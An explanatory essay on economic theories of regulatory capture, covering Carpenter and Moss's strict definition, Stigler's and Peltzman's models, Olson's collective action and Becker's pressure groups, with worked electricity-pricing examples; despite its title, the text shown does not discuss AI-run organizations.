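# Economic theories of regulatory capture and what they imply for AI-run organizations

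## What is regulatory capture, and what would prove it?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly bends its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Economists, political scientists and lawyers study it, mostly in American agencies that control prices, license firms to enter a market, or set standards for safety and pollution. Capture is also a common accusation in politics. Critics on both the left and the right blamed it for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

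A simple case involves a firm, an agency, a legislature and consumers. Suppose one company owns all the power lines in a state. Nobody else can sell electricity there, so the company could charge far more than its costs. The legislature has neither the time nor the engineers to set the price itself, so it creates an agency and tells it to hold the price to cost, including a normal return for investors. Economists call the legislature the political principal because it delegates the job and can reward or punish the agency through budgets, appointments and new laws. Consumers pay the bills and elect the legislature.

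If the true cost is 11 cents per kilowatt-hour and the agency allows 12, then on sales of a billion kilowatt-hours a year the company collects $10 million more than it needs to stay in business. This surplus is a rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep a firm or person in an activity. Firms that have competitors can also earn rents if they form a cartel, which is an agreement to limit output or keep prices up. A regulator can produce the same result by setting minimum prices and keeping new firms out. An interest group is any set of people or firms that share an interest in a decision and press for that interest. Examples include the electricity company, the factories that buy its power in bulk, and the union of its line workers.

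### Two views of why governments regulate

The public-interest view holds that governments regulate because the public demands a remedy for markets that work badly or unfairly. The electricity company fits this view well. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, traced the view to two assumptions common from 1887, when Congress first regulated the railroads, until the late 1950s: that markets are fragile if left alone, and that regulation costs almost nothing. If the view were right, regulation should cluster in industries that have few sellers or that harm outsiders, for example by polluting. Posner reported that some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Airlines, trucking, taxis and stockbroking all had controls on prices or entry, but few serious students of the airlines, for example, believed that anything peculiar to the airline market called for such controls.

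Defenders of the public-interest view replied that the agencies had honest aims but were badly managed. Posner found the evidence of mismanagement weak, but he took more seriously the argument that the job is difficult. A price regulator has to measure a firm's costs, and adequate tools for doing so may not exist. Legislatures also have less time to watch an agency as their other work grows. So an honest agency could still end up at 12 cents, and any test for capture has to distinguish that agency from a captured one.

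On the capture view, regulation serves the private groups that press for it. The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein developed an early form of the idea in the 1950s, in which regulated industries come to dominate their agencies over time. Posner thought this was a hypothesis without a theory behind it. He argued that it didn't explain why regulated firms would be the only group able to win over an agency, when their customers also care about the price, or why an industry strong enough to capture an agency would not have stopped the legislature from creating it. Nor did it predict which industry would capture an agency that oversees railroads, truckers and barge lines competing for the same freight. The economist George Stigler had already offered a more general theory in 1971, in which industries acquire regulation much as buyers acquire goods.

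### A strict definition

Many writers use the term "regulatory capture" loosely. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the economic literature, applies it to any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the same wording in a discussion of technology companies. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study of AI companies' influence on legislation, uses "corporate capture" for cases where public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people, without mentioning what the corporations intended. Shapiro's *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012) separates two uses that are often conflated. Some writers use "capture" to describe who has influence in an agency, and others use it to accuse the agency of failing the public, so a critic may be right about the influence but wrong about the failure.

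People also make accusations of capture selectively. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, gathered the views of interest groups that had taken part in making 41 regulations and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration. Even when given the same definition of capture, groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether it was captured, and those that had not got the outcome they wanted were more likely to think it was.

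Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture much more strictly. Regulation must shift, consistently or repeatedly, from serving the public to serving the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favourable ruling is therefore not enough. The definition covers statutes as well as agency decisions. It doesn't specify the means, so an implicit bribe, a threat or a campaign of persuasion could each qualify. Carpenter and Moss use "industry" as shorthand, since a labour union could in principle capture regulation too.

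They derive three requirements for anyone who claims to have found capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is the hardest part of a capture claim to establish. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom 2013) points out that every such claim depends on a judgement about what regulation would have looked like without capture, and that people can defend almost any policy as good for the public. Carpenter and Moss insist only that the claimant state and defend a standard, such as the repeated choices of democratic majorities or the calculations of welfare economics. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested a more workable benchmark, the intent of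 the statute, partly because courts already compare agency decisions with statutes. However, Shapiro notes that an industry can get its wishes written into the law itself, and this benchmark would miss such cases because the agency would be carrying out the law as intended.

### Why a gain for the industry is not enough

A simpler test for capture is to ask who benefits from a policy. Stigler recommended something close to this. He argued that a policy's announced goals may have little to do with what it does, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The rule is appealing because legislators don't announce when a bill is meant to protect a cartel.

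Noll (1989), in *Economic perspectives on the politics of regulation*, warned that such reasoning faces "the lurking danger of tautology". Regulation always moves income from some people to others, and so does removing it. Joskow and Noll (1981), in *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, observe that any major change in regulatory policy leaves some groups better off and others worse off. Anyone who looks for winners will find them, along with an organization that represents them. If that counted as proof of capture, the test would be uninformative, because every regulation would count as captured.

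Stigler said his theory would be contradicted if a group with much to gain and low costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. To test this, a researcher has to measure the gains and the costs of political action independently of who won. Carpenter and Moss complain that a generation of economists uncritically inferred capture from the effects of regulation.

Causes other than capture can produce the same pattern of winners. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter lists several, including ordinary political representation and public and industry interests that happen to coincide. For instance, an electricity company and its customers both dislike blackouts, so a decision to pay for sturdier lines may please both.

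The history of American radio shows how the shortcut misleads. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers attributed this to established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, two of the book's contributors went back to the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up frequencies. Broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero".

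The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil drilling before the 2010 spill, is a more contested case. Shapiro treats it as a clear example of capture because the oil industry largely drove the agency's policy, and the result was eleven deaths and an environmental disaster. Christopher Carrigan, another contributor to the book, accepts that the industry had influence and that some officials took bribes and gifts, but also finds that voters and elected legislators wanted more drilling and gave the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. Shapiro and Carrigan agree on many of the facts but disagree about how much of the agency's conduct the industry caused, which can't be determined from a list of who benefited.

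### An invented case

Suppose the electricity company's price stays at 10 cents for years, and then the agency raises it to 12 over three successive reviews. A consumer group alleges capture.

The group first needs a standard, which it takes from the statute: the price should equal the cost of supplying power reliably and efficiently, including a normal return on capital. An engineer or accountant could refute the group's estimate of that price, as required.

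The shift is smaller than the 2-cent rise, because the company's costs have also risen. Higher fuel costs account for 0.4 cents and storm-proofing the lines for 0.6, so the justified price is 11 cents. The remaining cent is worth $10 million a year to the company. All three reviews erred in the company's favour, whereas honest measurement errors should sometimes favour consumers.

Finally, the group has to show that the company caused the shift. Internal memos show that managers estimated the cost at 11 cents while filing a study that put it at 12. The agency's staff drafted a price of 11 cents, then raised it after private meetings in which the company supplied no new data. In a neighbouring state with the same fuel costs and storms but no comparable campaign, the price settled at 11 cents. Together, this evidence makes a plausible case that the company knowingly caused the extra cent, though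 none of it comes from a controlled experiment.

The case for capture would fail if any one of three facts were different, even though the company would still gain $10 million. If the staff draft already proposed 12 cents before the company began its campaign, the company tried to influence the agency but did not cause the result. If a new governor had won an election on a promise to attract investment in power stations, and had appointed commissioners who favoured generous returns, the better explanation is representation. If the memos show that managers sincerely believed 12 cents was the right price, the company acted and the price moved, but nobody knowingly pushed the agency away from the public interest.

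### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, *B* is the benefit of a regulation, *K* its cost, and *C* the loss due to capture. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below a chosen threshold, most naturally zero.

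Suppose that the electricity company would charge 16 cents without the agency, that consumers buy the same amount at any price, and that the public interest depends only on what they pay. Holding the price to 11 cents saves them $50 million a year. If the agency costs $5 million to run and capture costs consumers $10 million, they still save $35 million. The capture is weak, and would become strong only if the price rose above 15.5 cents.

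How much influence an industry has over its regulator is a separate question from whether the capture is strong. If the regulation had been worth only $8 million a year after costs, the same $10 million loss would have made the capture strong. But an agency that served only the company might set the price at 15 cents and still leave consumers slightly better off than they would be with no agency.

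Strong capture can justify closing an agency, while weak capture calls for repairs to its design or procedures. Engstrom is very sceptical of reforms that rest on claims of strong capture, and argues that the research offers little solid evidence even for the classic account, in which concentrated interests systematically beat diffuse ones. Moss and Carpenter suspect some weak capture exists nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare, though they base this largely on case studies of American agencies.

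In the classic kind of capture, an industry uses rules to keep competitors out. For example, an electricity company might persuade the agency to refuse a licence to a rival supplier. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get the agency to make rules or enforcement weaker than the statute was meant to provide or than would serve the public interest. For example, the company might persuade the agency to stop inspecting its lines. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is now probably more common, because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, and firms mostly want less of it. Posner, writing in the same book four decades after his article, saw the same change but concluded that the term "capture" had lost its meaning and might as well be dropped.

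Deregulation is an odd cure for corrosive capture, since it would further weaken rules that the industry had already weakened. Where such capture is strong, Moss and Carpenter point instead to replacing the agency, as the US Department of the Interior did with the Minerals Management Service, and as France did with its medicines regulator after the scandal over the drug Mediator.

### Must the industry have meant it?

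Firms rarely leave evidence of intent as clear as the hypothetical electricity company's memos, so a standard that requires proof of intent will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss concede this, but reply that false diagnoses are currently far more common than missed ones. They add that motive is a poor substitute for intent, because nearly every regulated firm has a motive to shape the rules in its favor.

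Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss admit that proof remains elusive even for the case that comes closest, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which formerly regulated American airlines. Wallach also notes that the definition may exclude subtler kinds of influence, such as officials gradually adopting an industry's outlook. Carpenter and Moss accept this, counting a shift in prevailing ideas as capture only if firms deliberately worked for it and it harmed the public. Their definition does not address the harder question of what intent would mean in a firm where no person makes the decisions.

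Shapiro would reverse the burden of proof. If an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, observers should presume capture and let the agency or the firms rebut the charge. Shapiro reasons that most regulatory statutes require agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while industry wants the weakest regulation it can get, so steady agreement between an agency and its industry is suspicious. The consumer group would no longer need the memos, because the agency, which holds the records, would have to explain its 12 cents.

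This works best for safety and pollution rules, where the firm's wishes and the public's usually conflict. It works less well for prices, since a price that is too low leaves the network short of investment and eventually hurts consumers too. It also doesn't fully answer Noll's objection, because an agency can repeatedly side with an industry for good reasons. The presumption seems strong enough to justify opening an investigation, but not to decide its outcome. If the suspicion is false, an audit wastes some staff time, whereas closing the agency would let the electricity company charge 16 cents.

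## Why would an industry want to be regulated?

The theory that industries seek regulation grew from a study of electricity prices. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of them did not yet regulate electricity companies. After allowing for incomes, urbanization, fuel costs and hydroelectric power, they found that prices were less than 5% lower in the regulated states, a difference that could have been due to chance. Until then, economists had largely assumed that regulation held down monopolies' prices.

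Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student and later colleague, explained in the Chicago Booth Review (1993) that errors in preparing the data had made the estimated gap too small. The corrected figures imply that regulation cut prices by about a quarter, though the result is still statistically weak. The dispute has continued in later work. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* reports that, for investment, the states' vulnerability to capture apparently outweighed any protection they gave companies against opportunistic regulators.

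The 1962 study nevertheless prompted economists to measure the effects of other regulations. By 1972, a survey of this work had found that where an industry would otherwise be competitive, as in much of transport, regulation typically reduced output and raised prices. Such rules help sellers at the expense of buyers, and economists wanted to know why governments adopted them.

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries buy regulation from politicians. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit.

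### What a state can give an industry

Governments can compel people to pay taxes and obey rules, which no private firm can do. Stigler listed four ways in which an industry could profit from this power:

- **Subsidy.** American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, whether or not they carried mail.
- **Control of entry.** Licences, quotas and tariffs keep out new competitors.
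- **Action on related products.** Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine, which is a substitute for butter, and to encourage bread, which is a complement.
- **Price-fixing.** A legal minimum price stops firms from undercutting one another.

An industry that has kept out new firms may still want price-fixing, because limiting the number of firms would not be enough to keep prices high. A trucking firm, for example, could add trucks under its existing licence and cut its prices to fill them.

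Cash, seemingly the simplest of these favours, tends to attract competitors. Suppose ten oil refiners persuade a government to pay their industry $100 million a year. At first each gets $10 million, but the subsidy draws in new refiners, who claim a share. Once there are twenty, each gets $5 million, and more will enter until the subsidy no longer makes it worthwhile. A rule against new refiners would let the original ten keep their gains.

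Stigler used this reasoning to explain the quotas that then limited American oil imports. The quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, yet the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The official justification was national defence, but a tariff would have protected domestic oil more cheaply because the treasury would have kept the profits from restricting imports. Stigler argued that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner, but they received the quotas themselves. Producers who owned American oil fields had less to fear from newcomers, so a tariff or a cash payment would have suited them as well as quotas did. In general, an industry should prefer cash only when its supply cannot easily expand.

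Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking and bus companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1966, even though road freight grew enormously and applications for new licences had passed 5,000 a year.

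Stigler also cited an estimate that federal control of deposit insurance had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%. The estimate came from Peltzman's doctoral research, which Stigler had at first refused to believe because he still thought regulation was mostly ineffective. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he told Peltzman to come back in six months "with the right answer", but eventually relented.

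### Why the public doesn't stop it

Most of these favours cost the public more than the industry gains, so a well-informed majority should vote them down, but Stigler thought voters had little reason to become well informed. A traveller choosing between a train and a plane has a reason to compare them, because the traveller bears the consequences of a bad choice. A voter chooses a representative who will decide hundreds of questions, and one vote almost never changes the result. The economist Anthony Downs had called this rational ignorance: learning about most policies takes a voter more time and effort than it is worth.

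Politicians need votes and money. An industry can offer campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler conjectured that so many politicians were lawyers because companies could reward them by hiring their law firms. A legislator who turns down ten industries makes ten determined enemies and wins little gratitude from voters who never heard about the decisions. Competition between parties limits how much a party can demand in return for its help.

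This still leaves the question of why firms organize more easily than their customers. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a shared interest is not enough to make people act together. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who contributed nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the effort to others. In a large group, moreover, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference.

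Suppose a proposed rule would cost 10 million people $5 each and bring ten firms $4 million each. The public would lose $50 million and the firms would gain $40 million, leaving the country $10 million worse off. Suppose also that either side could spend $500,000 on a campaign that would shift the chance of the rule passing by 25 percentage points.

For one firm, a 25-point better chance of gaining $4 million is worth $1 million, so it would pay for the whole $500,000 campaign by itself if necessary. The same shift is worth $12.5 million to the public, more than to the ten firms together, but that is only $1.25 per person, and nobody will spend $500,000 to gain $1.25. If everyone contributed, the campaign would cost 5 cents each. But collecting 5 cents from 10 million people would probably cost more than it raised, and anyone who refused to pay would get the same protection. For most people,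 a gain of $1.25 would not even justify spending half an hour reading about the rule.

The number of firms matters as much as the total at stake. If 10,000 firms shared the same $40 million, each would stand to gain $4,000, and the better odds would be worth only $1,000 per firm. No firm would fund the campaign alone, so the industry would have much the same difficulty organizing as the public.

Olson found that real industries were usually closer to ten firms than to 10,000. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups could organize too, but they generally needed selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and their dues also paid for its lobbying. Consumers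 rarely have similar incentives. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) observed that no major country has most of its consumers in organizations that work mainly for them.

Olson argued that a single industry has an advantage on questions that few others follow, such as a tariff on its product. Business as a whole does not always win, because it is another large group that is hard to organize. He noted that it had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social-welfare programmes.

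Size can also help a group. Oliver (2014) points out in *Paradox of Group Size* that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute, and that women and African Americans have built far larger movements in the United States than much smaller groups have. A campaign doesn't need everyone to join. In the example, a few hundred angry or wealthy consumers might be enough, and a population of 10 million is more likely to include them than one of 10,000. Olson's argument is a good reason to expect consumers to be under-represented, but it doesn't show that they will lose any particular fight.

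### Did railroads set the limits on trucks?

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Better roads and engines had recently let trucks compete with railroads for freight between cities, and the railroads responded partly by seeking state regulation. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and could therefore compete with the trains.

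Stigler used three variables to predict each state's weight limit for trucks. The first was the number of trucks on farms for every 1,000 agricultural workers, since farmers who owned trucks would want high limits. The second was the average distance that railroads carried freight. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads with long hauls had less reason to oppose high limits. The third was the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface, because the public would worry less about heavy trucks where the roads could bear them.

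The table converts Stigler's estimates into pounds. Each figure is the change in the weight limit associated with one variable when the other two stay the same.

| | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers | +3,360 lb | +4,370 lb |
| 100 more miles in the average rail haul | +2,870 lb | +7,880 lb |
| 10 percentage points more high-quality highway | +2,640 lb | +2,530 lb |
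| States in the sample | 48 | 46 |
| R-squared | 0.502 | 0.243 |

R-squared is the share of the variation between states that the three variables together account for, which is about half for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana are missing from the second column because Stigler could not convert their load limits into total weights.

All the estimates have the sign that Stigler expected. He described all three variables as statistically significant, but highway quality is not significant in the six-wheel equation. Its t-value, which compares an estimate with its margin of error, is only 1.15, and researchers usually look for about 2.

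Carrigan and Coglianese (2016) object in *Capturing Regulatory Reality* that the results also fit a public-interest explanation. Drawing on work by Daniel Carpenter, they suggest that states with long rail hauls may have been thinly populated. Trains would travel farther to reach scattered customers, and heavy trucks would endanger fewer people, so a government that cared only about safety might also have set higher limits in those states. Stigler's own highway variable also represents a public concern.

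The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain this way, since serving a second railroad station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road. They are better evidence of railroad influence than the regressions, but they come from only two states. They also show one industry using the regulation of another, rather than seeking rules for itself.

### Who gets a licence requirement?

Occupational licensing is a more typical example. A licence requirement makes it a crime to practise an occupation without permission, so it protects existing members from new competitors. Stigler expected an occupation to win licensing sooner if it had many members to vote for it, and if they were concentrated in cities, where they could organize more easily. He examined 11 occupations, including barbers, lawyers and embalmers, and tried to predict the year each state first regulated each one.

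Stigler admitted that the results were weak. Of the 22 estimates, he counted only nine as statistically significant, though all nine had the expected sign. The two variables explained a third of the variation for veterinarians and less than 1% for embalmers. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities was clearly associated with earlier licensing, but the number of members was not. This fits Olson's emphasis on ease of organization better than the idea that large occupations win because they have more votes. Veterinarians' main customers, livestock farmers, were a well-defined group that could resist licensing, and states with more livestock licensed veterinarians later.

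Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professions using 1960 data. The licensed professions had higher incomes, and their members were less likely to work for businesses, which would have had a reason to oppose licensing. But licensing can itself raise incomes, and Stigler assumed that the licensed professions had already earned more before they were licensed. He claimed only "a modicum" of additional support for the theory.

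Carrigan and Coglianese note that the public-interest view could also explain the city result. If licensing protects customers who can't judge quality for themselves, states might introduce it first where more people buy the service.

Later research casts doubt on that defence, at least for many modern licences. Econlib's overview of the evidence reports that licensing raises prices by 3% to 13% and has mixed effects on quality, though there are some signs that the early licensing of physicians and midwives was beneficial. IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* finds little evidence that licensing improves quality, health or safety in developed countries. FREOPP's *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth in America*, which draws on surveys in many countries, estimates that a fifth to a quarter of workers need a government licence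 and that licensed workers earn 8% to 15% more as a result.

Higher prices without better service fit Stigler's theory, and studies of the rules for starting a business have also found that those rules limit entry. But these findings don't show that the occupations or firms asked for the rules.

### How far does the theory reach?

Carrigan and Coglianese argue that Stigler made industry control sound almost inevitable on the basis of very little data. He studied two kinds of state regulation, which can't support a claim about regulation "as a rule". In an essay for ProMarket, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rulemaking from 2009 to 2012, found the claim hard to reconcile with the thousands of rules he had worked on. One required the Postal Service to collect electronic data on certain foreign packages, mainly to reduce the supply of opioids, and it is not obvious which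 industry would have wanted it. Stigler did acknowledge that some rules burden the industry they cover, and that even a large industry may not get everything it wants.

There can also be an innocent reason why few new companies enter a regulated industry. In ProMarket (2021), Carpenter described a drug regulator that wants only to approve safe products, but has years of evidence about established companies and little about new ones. It can reasonably trust the established companies more, which would give them a lasting advantage without their having influenced anyone. Carpenter and colleagues found that this model fitted the US Food and Drug Administration's behaviour much better than Stigler's did. Established drug companies had also fought the major drug laws of 1938 and 1962, even though they stood to gain most from the barriers those laws created.

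Carrigan and Coglianese also criticize Stigler for treating legislators and agency officials as if they were the same. An appointed commissioner doesn't need votes or campaign money to stay in office, as a legislator does, but may depend on the legislature for a budget or reappointment. Stigler's account of what industries offer politicians therefore explains the passing of a law better than it explains an agency's later decisions.

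In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman suggests that Stigler's theory is more useful for explaining what happens after a law passes than why it passes. Industries often resist new regulation, as they did with the labour laws of the 1930s and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s. Once an agency exists, they usually play a prominent part in what it does, because they know what is at stake and are organized enough to press their interests. Any other group that wants to influence the agency has to organize as well.

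## Why does one industry rarely get everything it wants?

Stigler's theory explains why politicians do favours for an industry, but not how large the favours will be. If customers never noticed what a rule cost them, a politician could let the industry charge as much as a perfect cartel would. Peltzman (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* and concluded that a politician looking for support would nearly always keep the price below that level.

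### How much should a politician give?

The politician in the model wants the largest possible majority. Suppose that *n* of the *N* voters share a benefit and the rest pay for it. If *f* is the probability that a beneficiary supports the politician, and *h* the probability that one of the others opposes, the majority is

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Beneficiaries are more likely to support the politician when each of them gains more, after subtracting what the group spends on organizing itself and placating the losers. Losers are more likely to oppose the politician when each of them pays more. Each extra dollar transferred adds less support than the one before, so the politician stops when another dollar would add as much opposition as support.

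The number of winners is limited too. Adding a beneficiary gains a possible supporter and removes a possible opponent, but it also shrinks everyone else's share. Stigler had thought, in line with Olson's logic, that the cost of organizing would keep the winning group small. Peltzman found this uncertain, because a group that spends more on organizing has less left to placate the losers. The politician may then do better with fewer losers, and so a larger winning group.

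When a government regulates a price, the producers want it higher and the consumers want it lower. Raising the price a little is worthwhile for the politician as long as

(support per unit of profit) × (extra profit) > (support lost among consumers)

and the best price is the one at which the two sides are equal. At the price a cartel would choose, profit is at its peak, so a slight change in price hardly affects it. Consumers, however, would still welcome a cut. The politician can please them at almost no cost to the industry, and so sets a price below the cartel's even if the producers are the only group that gains from regulation.

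This assumes that consumers react to prices, although Stigler thought most voters had little reason to follow such matters. Joskow and Noll suggest that unorganized voters might react if a rival politician tells them what they are losing, which the politician can gain from doing once the losses are large enough to affect how people vote.

### A numerical example

Suppose buyers want 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 20 to make. The industry's profit is then (*p* − 20) × (100 − *p*). Suppose also that the politician's net support equals this profit minus 40 times the price.

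| Price | Industry profit | Opposition (40 × price) | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (competition) | 0 | 800 | −800 |
| 30 | 700 | 1,200 | −500 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 1,600 | −400 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 2,000 | −500 |
| 60 (monopoly) | 1,600 | 2,400 | −800 |

Only the differences in net support matter, so the minus signs have no significance. Support is highest at a price of 40, where the industry earns 1,200, three-quarters of the monopoly profit. Raising the price from 39 to 40 adds 41 to profit and 40 to opposition, so support rises slightly. Going from 40 to 41 would add only 39 to profit and another 40 to opposition, so support would fall. At the monopoly price, a cut from 60 to 59 would reduce profit by 1 and opposition by 40.

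The size of the compromise depends on how strongly consumers react. If opposition were only 10 times the price, the politician would choose a price of 55, and the industry would earn 1,575, or 98% of the monopoly profit. Peltzman acknowledged that the model alone can't show whether the regulated price differs more than trivially from the monopoly or competitive one, so he focused on what should happen when costs or demand change.

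### Sharing good and bad luck

In the example, every unit of profit is worth the same amount of support. Peltzman assumed instead that each extra unit is worth less than the last. One formula with this property is 30 × ln(profit) − price, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best price under this formula is still 40.

Suppose the industry faces a new fixed cost of 475, such as a yearly safety inspection. An unregulated monopoly would keep charging 60 and bear the whole cost, because a fixed cost doesn't change which price earns the most. But the politician raises the price from 40 to 45. The industry's profit falls by 300, to 900, and its customers bear the rest of the cost through the higher price.

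If demand grows or costs fall, the politician can split the gain in the same way, allowing higher profits while still holding prices below what the industry would like. Peltzman therefore expected regulation to favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms. In the 1930s, for instance, the National Recovery Administration let American industries agree on prices, despite long-standing laws against cartels. On Peltzman's theory, this was a normal response to a slump.

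The theory also implies that a high profit doesn't by itself show that a regulator has sided with a firm. When costs fall, a regulator seeking political support lets profits rise and prices drop together, so the most profitable regulated firms should tend to have the lowest prices.

### Which industries attract regulation?

A politician gains most by regulating an industry whose price is far from the one that maximizes support. In the table, moving either a competitive industry or a monopoly to a price of 40 adds 400 to net support. If a few large firms already charge 45, regulating them adds only 25.

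This could explain why American governments regulated electricity and telephones, where one firm could often supply a whole area most cheaply, as well as trucking, taxis and barbers, where many firms could compete. Peltzman conceded that it doesn't explain why governments left so many competitive shops and manufacturers unregulated.

Growth should also attract regulation, since it creates more income to redistribute. Peltzman pointed to electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. These examples are suggestive, but he chose them after the fact and did not compare them with fast-growing industries that stayed unregulated.

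The model also predicts that producers will do better where buyers and sellers respond little to price, because a price rise then brings in more profit. Farming fits this prediction, since its supply and demand are both thought to respond weakly to price and governments have long supported its prices. Airlines, trucking, railroads and taxis fit the model less well. Their average costs stay level or fall as output grows, which should tilt regulation towards consumers. Yet regulators ran these industries much like cartels, a result Peltzman called "obviously troublesome".

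### Why some customers pay for others

Regulated prices often involve a cross-subsidy, in which some customers pay more than their service costs so that others can pay less. Suppose the electricity company from the earlier example sells 90% of its power in towns, where supplying a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, and 10% in the countryside, where it costs 20. If the agency sets a single price at the average cost of 11 cents, and total sales are a billion kilowatt-hours a year, town customers overpay by $9 million a year and rural customers underpay by the same amount.

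A cartel would have no obvious reason to subsidize customers who are expensive to serve. Earlier writers had explained such subsidies as concessions to whichever customers complained loudest. Peltzman argued that they arise because regulators seek political support. A regulator who makes one group bear all of a high cost provokes strong opposition from that group, and can reduce it by spreading some of the cost over everyone. Customers who are expensive to serve should therefore benefit, even if they have no special political influence.

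Cross-subsidies also give a regulator a reason to keep out competitors. A new company could offer power at 10.5 cents in the towns and ignore the countryside, leaving the agency with nobody to subsidise rural supply. A regulator might therefore want barriers to entry even if established firms had never asked for them, whereas Stigler treated such barriers as a favour to those firms, so a barrier to entry is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears.

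Peltzman tested the idea on airline fares, using the economist Theodore Keeler's estimates of prices and costs on 29 American routes. The cost per mile falls with distance because much of a flight's cost doesn't depend on its length. A profit-seeking cartel would raise its markup with distance up to about 600 miles, the range in which cars and trains compete with planes, but not much beyond that. A regulator spreading costs among passengers would let the markup keep rising, so that people on long flights helped pay for short ones.

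The 1968 figures matched the second pattern. A 10% increase in distance went with an increase of about 1.6% in the ratio of price to cost, on flights both shorter and longer than 600 miles. By 1974 the relationship had disappeared. The Civil Aeronautics Board had decided to base fares on costs, and between 1968 and the mid-1970s fares on the shortest flights more than doubled, while fares on the longest rose by less than 30%. Peltzman admitted that the model offered no insight into this change.

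Regulation can also hurt producers. Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, noted that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads and trucking, had made railroads keep more capacity than they needed. He described this as a huge tax on the railroads' owners for the benefit of a few shippers. This policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that the commission existed to run a cartel for the railroads.

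The details don't entirely fit the support model either. The commission could have spread the cost of unprofitable short routes among all the railroads by changing how they divided their joint revenue. It didn't, and several short-haul railroads went bankrupt while long-haul ones did much better. Peltzman could not explain why the commission seemed so much more eager to build a coalition of customers than one of producers.

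### When waste strengthens the opposition

In Peltzman's model, a politician weighs one group against another. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) focuses on the groups themselves. In this model, taxpayers and subsidy recipients each spend money on political pressure. The size of the transfer depends on the balance of that pressure and hardly at all on the government's own preferences.

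The transfer also depends on its deadweight cost, the amount by which the losers' loss exceeds the winners' gain. In the numerical example, raising the price from 20 to 40 gives the industry 1,200 but costs buyers 1,400, partly because some of them stop buying things they valued at more than they cost to make. Raising it from 40 to 60 gives the industry another 400 and costs buyers another 1,000. Each unit of profit costs buyers about 1.17 in the first step and 2.50 in the second. As the deadweight cost grows, buyers have more reason to resist and the industry has less to gain by pushing further.

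*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (Bullock, 2008) models a farm subsidy in an invented market where 130 units initially sell at $2.60 each. To raise farmers' profits by $60, the government pays them $1 per unit. Consumers gain $90 from lower prices, but taxpayers pay $170, so $20 is wasted. If farmers could expand production more easily, the same $60 gain would take a subsidy of about $1.28 per unit, and $38.25 would be wasted. In a version with lobbying based on Becker's model, farmers who could expand more easily received a smaller transfer.

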